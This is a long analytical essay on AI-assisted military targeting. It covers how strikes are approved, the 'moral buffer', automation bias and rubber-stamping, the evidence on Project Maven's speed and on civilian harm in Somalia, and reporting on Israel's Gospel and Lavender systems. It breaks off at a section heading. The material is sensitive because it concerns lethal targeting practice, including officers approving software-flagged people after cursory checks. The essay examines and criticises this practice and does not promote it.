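# Fast Approval of AI-Recommended Targets and the Moral Buffer

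## How a target is approved and what a moral buffer is

AI-assisted targeting means using software to find, rank or recommend the people, buildings and equipment that an armed force might attack. A person then decides whether to approve each recommendation. A simplified version of that person's screen shows a queue of proposed targets, each with a confidence score that shows how strongly the data support the recommendation. The queue holds only targets whose score passed a threshold that somebody chose earlier. The officer opens an entry, looks at the imagery and a short summary, and presses a button to approve or reject the target before moving to the next one.

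Real targeting screens vary. The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and planning platform, built by Palantir. The U.S. Army says it processes battlefield data, including imagery and full-motion video, to speed up decisions. When Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's AI chief, demonstrated it at a Palantir event, he clicked the mouse three times after a target was detected. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of them presumably never work on targets, since the platform also handles logistics and budgets.

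*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the platform with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before it. That figure doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. Critics of such systems also argue that fast approval makes killing feel like somebody else's decision. Judging either criticism requires knowing what happens before and after a person approves a target.

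### From nomination to damage assessment

Armed forces differ in how they divide the work of approving a target, but the American process is well documented. It begins with nomination, when an analyst proposes a target and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, legal and planning information about it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* makes it a basic rule that a target is important only if it supports something the enemy does that the commander needs to affect.

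Software is most visible at this step. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe systems that compare a person's daily behaviour with that of people the military already suspects, and flag the person if the patterns correlate. The analyst learns only that the patterns are similar, and someone still has to work out what the similarity means.

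The next step is vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate and current. Under American joint doctrine as it stood in 2018, this step was optional. A commander could ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target that had a high risk of being misidentified or that might have both civilian and military uses. The drafters reasoned that vetting every target would overload the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky ones. They added that the agencies' answers do not bind the commander and that the agencies do not share the risk of the strike. That last point reads like an attempt to prevent a moral buffer, in which people start to feel that whoever checked a target also decided to strike it. Software can help with vetting by gathering communications, satellite imagery and biometric data, all of which *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze,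 Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists among the inputs to such tools, but the gathered data may still be out of date.

The target then goes to legal review, where a board checks it against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when troops may use force. Military lawyers, known in the US as judge advocates, advise on the law and how to interpret those rules. Targets that pass go onto a list, some with restrictions. Hospitals, schools and embassies normally belong on a separate no-strike list.

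Staff then match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians and their property, a step the Americans call collateral damage estimation. The U.S. Air Force (2026) still includes this step in target development in an instruction issued on 8 June. If the estimate is high enough, the decision moves up to the defense secretary or the president. Blanchard and Bruun report suggestions that software could improve these estimates by mapping critical infrastructure. They also note that a U.S. start-up advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose the munition.

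For planned strikes, the commander receives a ranked list of targets and approves, rejects or amends it. "A human approved the strike" can therefore mean that a human approved a list that included the target. Software that ranks the targets has some influence even if it never explicitly recommends a strike, because it affects which targets people look at.

A crew then confirms that the target is at the location listed in the file and that attacking it still makes sense, and carries out the strike. Software can track the target and suggest which aircraft or weapon to use. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, using software if they have it, and recommend whether to strike again. The assessment is also a late chance to discover that the target was the wrong one. Reviewers who never hear the results can't learn which approvals were mistakes.

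How much of this happens before the final click depends on the type of target. Staff select and review a deliberate target in advance, with time to put it into a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for that, usually within the current 24-hour period. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile, because planners can schedule a strike on a vehicle, and a building can turn up as a target at the last minute. The same general standards of diligence apply to both types, but staff may know much less about a dynamic target when the strike goes ahead.

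A short review time is hard to interpret without knowing how much scrutiny came before it. Thirty seconds may be enough to confirm a bunker that a team studied for three weeks, but for a person whom software flagged that morning, it could be the only human scrutiny. The study behind a deliberate target may also be out of date, since it could have taken place two years earlier.

### Support and autonomy

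A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets or actions, but a person decides whether to use force. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun say the main difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas a person has to believe and act on a decision-support system's mistake before anyone gets hurt. Autonomous weapons also operate only at the strike stage, while decision-support software can be used at almost any stage of the targeting process.

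Neither category requires AI in the modern sense. Militaries have used computerised aids for decades, and Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and it's often difficult to reconstruct how they got from input to output. The same researchers are wary of the word "support" because it implies that software strengthens the person's role, when software can also weaken it.

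The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Other arrangements fall between the two. Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft in the Iraq war, killing three pilots. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator who does nothing lets the attack go ahead under a veto, but stops it if the system requires approval.

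Blanchard and Bruun argue that this difference can vanish too, because a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if operators passively approve whatever it recommends. That seems right about errors, since a check that never stops anything can't prevent them. The argument is less convincing about responsibility, because the person pressing the button has still done something that a crew watching an automatic launcher has not, whether or not that person feels the difference.

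### The moral buffer and two other complaints

A moral buffer is a feature of a tool or procedure that lets users feel less responsible for harm they help cause. The engineer Mary Cummings used the term in the title of *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and developed it in the 2006 paper, which treats a buffer as an added layer of ambiguity between people and their actions. Cummings distinguished it from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for suspending one's own moral standards in order to act badly. A buffer in the tool or procedure can make disengagement easier.

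The clearest illustration in the 2006 paper is APACHE, a scoring system hospitals use to judge when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers meant it as one source of advice. Cummings feared that overworked staff would come to treat a reliable score as the default, and could then tell themselves that the computer had made the decision to withdraw life support. A smaller example is a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Cummings thought the dog added to the planners' detachment from the deaths they were planning.

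These are arguments by analogy. Cummings presented the buffer as a possibility that designers should take seriously, but did not measure it in people who approve strikes.

Moral buffering is only the claim that the reviewer feels less responsible while the work is going on. Critics of fast approval often confuse it with two other complaints. One is that a short review misses errors, which concerns how many bad recommendations the reviewer catches with the time and information available. The other is that nobody can be held responsible after a wrongful strike, which concerns law and institutions. Blanchard and Bruun set out the usual position that legal responsibility rests with humans and cannot pass to a machine. They see a difficulty in tracing that responsibility when the software is opaque and many people had a hand in designing, configuring and using it.

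Each of the three can hold without the others. A conscientious officer with 15 seconds and a blurred image may miss an error and feel terrible about it for years. An officer who feels nothing may approve a hundred targets that all turn out to be correct. A commander may feel no responsibility and still face a court-martial if the orders and logs are clear. Others feel deeply responsible even though no investigator can establish who decided what.

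Missed errors, a weaker sense of responsibility and eroded accountability are easy to confuse, partly because each can affect the others. Cummings moves fairly freely between the last two, and cites flight-simulator research in which people who had to justify their performance relied less blindly on automation, so accountability might reduce errors. But these links are a reason to measure each one separately. Neither evidence that reviewers miss mistakes nor a clear chain of command shows how responsible the reviewers feel.

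### What a queue, a short review and a score could each do

A long queue could create a moral buffer by changing how the officer sees the job. With 80 entries waiting, the job can seem to be clearing the list, and each approval is a small part of that. The officer shares the work with whoever filled the queue and whoever will fire. Cummings noted that people feel less responsible for a task when they work in groups, and suggested that they may come to treat the computer as another member of the group. Because the queue also splits up the work, the officer may never see how one approval fits into the campaign.

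A moral buffer can form without software, because target lists, boards and legal sign-offs already spread a decision across many people. A fair test would therefore compare the AI-assisted queue with the staff process it replaced, rather than with a single commander deciding alone.

A short review works by a different mechanism. It leaves the reviewer little time to form a picture of who is in a building, and without one the reviewer knows only in the abstract that people may die. Cummings drew here on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and his remark that a bombardier can know his weapons kill without feeling anything about it. A very short review can also lead the reviewer to assume, sometimes correctly, that the real checking happened earlier. Cummings cautioned designers about interfaces that demand a very quick decision. But people can still feel the seriousness of a quick decision,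 and a soldier who fires in half a second may be troubled by it for life. Causation could also run the other way, with reviewers spending less time on a decision because they already feel it isn't theirs.

The score gives the reviewer a reason for approval that comes from other people. Engineers built the model, a superior or a committee set the threshold, and the target scored above it, so the reviewer can experience approval as applying a rule. This is the APACHE worry applied to targeting, and it seems the most specific to software of the three mechanisms. But a score could also weaken the buffer. An officer who sees a middling score has been warned that the recommendation is doubtful and can hardly claim ignorance afterwards. Much would depend on whether the reviewer understands what the score measures, since a confidence score is not necessarily the probability that the target is correct.

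### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People with this bias assume the output is right, so they stop looking for evidence against it or discount what they find. This is a fault in how they form beliefs, whereas a moral buffer concerns whose act the killing seems to be.

An analyst who trusts the software far too much and approves a wrong target, but regards every approval as a personal decision to kill, shows automation bias without a moral buffer. Now consider an officer who suspects that one recommendation in ten is wrong but approves them all because headquarters chose the threshold. The moral buffer explains these approvals, since the officer doesn't overtrust the software.

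Both officers may end up rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations in a way that would hardly differ if the recommendations were wrong. The term describes the behaviour, whatever its cause, and fatigue, orders or lack of time could also produce it. A high approval rate doesn't establish that someone is rubber-stamping. If software has a precision of 90 per cent, 90 of every 100 targets it flags are correctly flagged, so a perfect reviewer approves 90 and someone who looks at nothing approves 100. At a precision of 99 per cent, they approve 99 and 100, and the totals are nearly useless for telling them apart. An outsider would have to compare how each treats the wrong recommendations, which requires knowing which ones were wrong.

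The remedies differ as well. Training and better displays might reduce automation bias by giving reviewers reasons to doubt a particular output, but they would do little to stop an officer who already doubts the output and approves the target anyway. If Cummings was right that the APACHE score's good record made it so easy to hand the decision over to it, more accurate software might even strengthen the moral buffer.

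## The push to produce targets faster, 2003 to 2023

### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are an early example of people acting on a computer's classification before they could check it. A Patriot battery defends troops and bases against missiles, and its computer sorts radar contacts into categories such as aircraft or ballistic missile. On 23 March 2003, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery shot it down. Ten days later, Patriot operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down too.

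Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that the crews trusted the automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, covers the episode only briefly, and the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado makes that crew look less careless. The aircraft had not responded to the battery's electronic identification query. The crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the ten-second veto Cummings described but still very short, and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

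When the crew fired on the Tornado, some of the best evidence against the classification hadn't arrived yet. More scepticism might have helped, but they mostly needed more time, and waiting could have killed them if the track had been a real missile.

Talbert thinks newer targeting software can fail in a different way. The Patriot operators could see the conflicting cues but gave them too little weight, whereas software that searches imagery and passes on only its best match may never show the commander the alternatives. Talbert calls this the triage trap. It differs from automation bias because even a sceptical reviewer can't weigh an option they are never shown.

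### Why analysis became the bottleneck

Air defence is an extreme case, since the target is flying towards the crew. In most other targeting, militaries lacked people to go through the intelligence. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and according to CSIS, some round-the-clock footage was never reviewed. CSIS cites an executive at the commercial satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Military drones and satellites collect far more, according to CSIS.

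Even the footage that people did watch took a long time to become useful. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who became the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, recalled that analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The figures sound like a rough estimate, but if they are close to right, the delay was mostly due to clerical work, and a tool that did that work could leave people more time to think about each target.

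Sources told The Guardian in December 2023 that Israel's air force had repeatedly run out of targets in earlier operations in Gaza. Analysts build up a bank of targets between wars, sometimes over months, and aircraft can use it up in days. After that, the pace of strikes depends on how fast analysts can find new targets. An empty list might also mean that the air force has already hit most of what was worth hitting. Under the American rule that a target matters only if it supports something the enemy does, running out isn't in itself a reason to find more.

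In response, the army set up a targeting directorate in 2019. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff at the time, described it to the Israeli news site Ynet in June 2023, a few months after leaving the post. He said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 war the directorate's "machine" generated 100 new ones a day. He said half of those were attacked.

This comparison is a poor measure of what AI did, though people often quote it as one. Spread over a year, 50 targets is about one a week, so the two figures imply a rise of roughly 700-fold. But Kochavi was comparing slow periods with the daily output of an 11-day war, when the whole organisation was working on targets. It would be fairer to compare daily output in the 2021 and 2014 wars, but he didn't give the 2014 figure. The directorate also had hundreds of officers and soldiers, and nobody has published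 a breakdown of how much they and the software each contributed. The 100 a day is the number of targets proposed, and about 50 a day were struck. Neither figure measures precision. Kochavi also had an interest in the unit's success because it was created under his command.

The reasoning behind the push is clearest in *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." In April 2024 The Guardian identified the author as Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book proposes a machine that would process huge amounts of data and generate thousands of potential targets in the middle of a war. Sariel argued that people can't process that much information and would produce too few targets per day no matter how many analysts were hired.

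Sariel saw this "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in deciding whether to approve them. Finding targets is Cukor's problem, and it's hard to object to software that searches video nobody would otherwise watch. But approval is slow partly because the person is supposed to be weighing whether to kill someone, so some of the delay is the safeguard. A machine that speeds up finding targets but not approving them will produce a long queue, which puts pressure on whoever approves. The book is one senior officer's argument, so it doesn't establish how Israeli units later reviewed targets.

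### Project Maven

The American programme began with the same complaint about analysts. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces it to Cukor's arrival at the Pentagon in 2016. Cukor joined a strategy group under the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, and persuaded Work to concentrate on AI. In 2017 Work signed a memo that created a team for "algorithmic warfare" and put Cukor in charge. Counterinsurgency supplied the drone footage and was one motive for the programme. The Wire China also lists China's rising military among the programme's origins, in its introduction to an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven.

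Maven reached the field quickly. By Manson's account, the military introduced Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner.

The early product was computer vision. Developers train a model on many images and videos so that it learns to recognize a truck or a person from above. The model then runs on live feeds, and when it finds a match, the software draws a yellow box around the object on the analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or corrects the label. At this point the software has found something that looks like a truck, but may have no information about who is inside or where they're going.

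The Maven Smart System puts such detections on one map with data from other sensors, such as radar and intercepted signals. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An analyst who sees a possible launcher on video can check whether another sensor detected anything there at the same time, without logging into another system or fetching a printout. The platform also shows which aircraft or guns are nearby, ranks them by measures such as distance and time to strike, and passes the request up the chain of command. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

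The first models weren't good. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news summary, reports that Manson's book puts their detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. It's unclear whether the models' errors were mostly overlooking real objects or marking harmless ones, which is much worse for civilians.

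Later versions of Maven came out of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested the system in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. Developers worked in 90-day cycles and used an exercise to check whether their latest changes had helped. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they could work with the developers to improve it. According to Probasco, the corps's commander, General Erik Kurilla, judged the programme more by how efficient targeting became than by software milestones. That was sensible management, but it also meant that success was defined largely by speed from early on.

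OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which excerpts a Bloomberg feature by Manson, describes the corps's first strike on a target that an AI program had located and identified. The target was a tank. Less than four years after that strike, in early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, and had helped narrow down targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria.

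### What the American figures measure

The best-known American figure comes from the same Bloomberg feature. One targeting operator estimated that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. He described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The figure is one person's estimate of his own peak rate of reviewing targets. It excludes any work colleagues did before the targets reached him, and it doesn't measure how many of the 80 were correct or how many were struck. Even so, it is the most informative figure from this period about approval, because it describes the reviewer's own work. By his estimate, Maven more than doubled the number of targets he could pass per hour, so he evidently did not use the software's help mainly to look longer at each one.

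Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, widely seen as the most efficient in US history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS repeats this comparison as the most striking public evidence of Maven's productivity.

The 2003 figure in the comparison looks doubtful. The US Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, puts the staff of the entire air operations centre at 1,966 on 21 March 2003. That staff ran a campaign of more than 41,000 sorties. Over 30 days, the centre also directed 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, a category reserved for leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other targets that turned up at short notice, or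 about 28 missions a day in total. Only part of the centre handled these missions, so the "two thousand" is probably the whole centre's headcount or close to it. If so, the comparison is between 20 people doing one job and a staff of 2,000 who had many other jobs to do as well.

Another difficulty with the Maven evidence is that the corps was firing at practice targets in an exercise, with no real families living nearby. Probasco's interviews support the claim that the software saved a great deal of labour, but not a precise hundredfold saving. A large saving is plausible because, in the older process she describes, staff collected data and sought permission by hand.

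Army leaders also hoped that Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, where a decision could mean dismissing a target as well as choosing one. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's account that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe the system's capacity, not how many targets anyone reviewed or struck. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, another summary of the reporting on Maven, says the time from detecting a target to striking it fell from hours to minutes. It could have fallen that far simply because messages no longer waited in an inbox, even if reviewers spent as long on each target as before.

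### The case for speed

The military argument for producing targets faster is strong, partly because some targets move. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* recounts that American forces could often work out roughly where a missile had come from, but needed several hours to process the intelligence, pass it on and get aircraft airborne. By then the crew had driven the launcher away. A launcher that escapes can fire at a city again the next night, so delay can also kill people, though counts of deaths from mistaken strikes don't include them.

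In Ukraine, the people doing the targeting need speed to survive. A gun gives away its position when it fires, and a crew that waits too long for its next target may be killed before it gets one. On one day in 2022, the American system Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. These were only proposals, but an outgunned army defending its own territory can lose people every day when it has too few usable ones. A war between the United States and China would presumably put American troops in a similar position. Talbert, who wants more human judgement in targeting, concedes that against such an enemy "slow can be dead", and that defences against missiles or drone swarms may have to act faster than people can.

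Speed can also make a strike more accurate. Intelligence goes out of date, and a strike ten minutes after a good identification is less likely to hit a family that has since arrived than one ten hours after. If software does the collecting, the analysts who used to spend 97 per cent of their time on it could examine each target more carefully. The software could also find evidence of civilians in footage that nobody would otherwise have watched. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of these systems but still list humanitarian advantages among the possible effects of greater speed and scale.

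Fast targeting can still include safeguards. In the military press article *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, Stutz (2003) describes how the time-sensitive targeting team of 2003 estimated the danger to civilians before each strike and then chose a weapon to reduce it. A defender of Maven could reasonably say that software lets a small staff do work that once took a large one, and that without it, the review would often still be fast, but unassisted.

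The argument for speed goes too far when people apply it to every target. Brigadier General John Cogbill, Central Command's deputy director of operations, said that "Shortening kill chains is universally good", a kill chain being the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. That's convincing for a missile launcher with its engine running, but much less so for a building that will still be there tomorrow, or for a person whom software has linked to an armed group on weak evidence. In those cases, another hour of checking usually does little harm and may show that the target is wrong.

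The accuracy argument also depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Its case for civilian safety holds only if they use that time to look more closely at the same number of targets, rather than to process more. Sariel's book, the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour and the operator who went from 30 targets to 80 all suggest that the time goes to more targets.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

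If faster, AI-assisted targeting protects civilians, the effect should appear in the record of strikes. In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept looked for it in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase.

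The number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. Bot Mutiny, which relays these counts, also reports that a Palantir spokesperson replied by calling Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article carried no response from the Pentagon.

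Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. Before Maven, there were about 0.39 recorded civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes from one in seven to one in five could easily be chance, because one in seven of the 64 strikes before Maven is only about nine strikes.

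Maven could still have led to more strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets, but much else changed in 2017. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

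Evidence from before and after Maven's arrival also points to policy. The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (2019) describes an Amnesty International report on three civilian men killed on 12 November 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, as they slept under a tree after a night's irrigation work. Amnesty blamed the broadened mandate. In 2025, after Trump returned to office and loosened the rules again, the United States carried out 124 strikes in Somalia. According to the research group New America, cited in DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), this was more than under Biden, Obama and George W. Bush combined. The military had Maven throughout Biden's term, so the software clearly doesn't produce a high strike count without a policy that permits one.

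A better design would compare the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months just after Maven arrived, or compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that didn't. The first comparison would include very few strikes. Outside researchers can't make the second, because information about which strikes used Maven is classified. The article concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". Its narrower conclusion, that the Somali record contains no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduces harm, is better supported. The record can't show that Maven increased harm either.

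In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, one of the men in the vehicle, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm.

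According to the published account, the software only detected a vehicle. The commander judged it a threat, in the middle of a raid and presumably with very little time. Maven worked as its designers intended, detecting something that people had overlooked, and without it the car might have driven on. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

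## The Gaza reports on the Gospel and Lavender, and the army's answer

The public knows what Maven detected near Barisha, but not how the commander judged the vehicle a threat. Israeli intelligence officers have described how such judgments were made in Gaza. Israel went to war there after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The officers' accounts appeared in two investigations by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The first, in November 2023, dealt partly with the Gospel, software that proposes buildings to attack. The second, in April 2024, revealed Lavender, which scores people. The officers spoke anonymously, and some of the best-known claims come from a single man, so it matters who made each claim and what that person was in a position to see.

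### The Gospel

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, along with official statements and testimony from Palestinians. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines surveillance data and recommends sites to bomb. According to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, Israel's targeting directorate collects drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source data, and records of how individuals and large groups move and behave.

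In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) guesses that when many reports about one militant mention the same location, the software suggests that location, which will often be his family's home. The army hasn't published the method, but the guess fits what the sources told +972. They said the Gospel recommended the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, including junior members.

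In a statement on 2 November 2023, the army said the Gospel allowed it to use automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the army also said in the statement that the system's recommendations go to a human analyst, who decides whether to pass them on to soldiers in the field.

The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, after 35 days of fighting, or about 430 a day. The army's four previous large operations in Gaza had averaged between roughly 100 and 190 a day, according to +972 Magazine's figures. The total doesn't show how many of the targets the Gospel proposed. The NZ Herald later reported that the army turned to the Gospel when the bank of targets it had built up over years ran low.

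Policy also explains many of the early strikes. The army said it bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days, and it classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, banks, universities and government offices. Three sources who had worked on such strikes in earlier wars said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said that every strike had a legitimate military target. An air force can find a residential tower without machine learning, so these strikes are weak evidence about the Gospel.

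Two sources described how people reviewed the Gospel's output. One had worked in the targeting directorate that Kochavi set up and later praised for its speed. This source said staff followed a checklist, that "there is no time to delve deep into the target", and that they felt judged by how many targets they generated. The other, a former intelligence officer who supplied the phrase about a mass assassination factory, said that a person goes over the targets before each attack but need not spend long on them.

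Neither source gave a review time. It is unclear how much of the current war the former officer saw, since several of the seven described procedures they knew from earlier operations. A senior officer in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post in 2023 that the army could, for the first time, generate new targets faster than it attacked them. That leaves a constant queue of targets, which helps to explain the hurry.

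### How Lavender scored people

The second investigation, Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, draws more directly on the war. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets. He labels five of them A. to E. but attributes many remarks to an unlabelled "source", so readers often can't tell how many of the six support a claim.

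By their account, Lavender held surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a confidence score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Developers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It learned which characteristics those members shared, then searched the rest of the population for the same characteristics. People with several of them received high scores.

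Sariel's book gives examples of characteristics such a machine could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or changing phones or addresses often. The book doesn't name Lavender, so the examples may not all apply to it. If they do, the war would have raised the ratings of people who had simply fled their homes. One source said Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime, losing them or giving them to a friend or a wife.

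The training data had a flaw that reviewers could not have seen from a person's rating. A source who worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. A model trained on rescue workers labelled as militants will treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as suspicious and flag other people who share it. The sources said Lavender wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

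In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified as "Col. Yoav", described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and added that people make the final decisions. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, while others shouted at them to bring more. Lowering the threshold added police and civil defence staff to the targets who, in his view, posed little danger to soldiers.

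Four of the six sources said Lavender marked about 37,000 people, which B. described as the peak. This figure counts proposed potential targets and does not measure how many people officers reviewed or aircraft struck. It is about 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population and somewhat more than the roughly 30,000 members Israel attributed to Hamas, though Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad. B. stressed that the number changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar".

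Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until then, but about two weeks into the war it authorised officers to adopt the lists wholesale because of this result.

This estimate of precision has some obvious weaknesses. Abraham describes the result both as affiliation with Hamas and as membership of its military wing, which is a stricter standard. The check also applies only to the threshold in use at the time. Lowering a threshold normally lets in weaker matches, so the precision of the lists was probably below 90 per cent on the days when B. and his colleagues lowered it. Abraham doesn't mention a second sample.

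### What the officers checked

Once the army had approved the lists, the sources said, officers had to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order. Officers did not have to find out why it had marked a person or look at the raw intelligence. For junior suspects, they only had to check that the person was male. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a software mistake.

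B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and checked dozens a day. He mentioned how quickly one can tell a man's voice from a woman's, so the check presumably involved listening to a recording. Abraham attributes the male-only rule to several sources but quotes only B. on the 20 seconds, so the figure is one officer's estimate of his own habit.

Ninety checks of 20 seconds each take half an hour. If B. did only dozens a day, the number of targets alone can't explain why he spent so little time on each, although he may have had plenty of other work. More likely, the army had decided that nothing else about a junior suspect was worth checking. One source defended this, arguing that a senior Hamas commander was worth an officer's time, but that with a junior militant you accept the software's margin of error, including the risk of attacking the wrong person, and "live with it".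 Another said there was no "zero-error" policy and that the army treated mistakes statistically.

These men knew the software was often wrong and went ahead under a rule that allowed for its errors. That isn't quite automation bias, though B. seems to have had some of that too, since he also said that the system had proven itself and that the checks had been more thorough at first.

The dates in the testimony don't fit together well. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army was saving bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If approval came two weeks into the war, it came at about the time that bombing stopped. But another source said the list of people under tracking didn't grow to include everyone Lavender marked until a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The officers may have worked in different places, and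 all were recalling a chaotic period. But the testimony can't establish how many weeks the 20-second check lasted, or how many strikes followed from it. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure.

### From a name to a house

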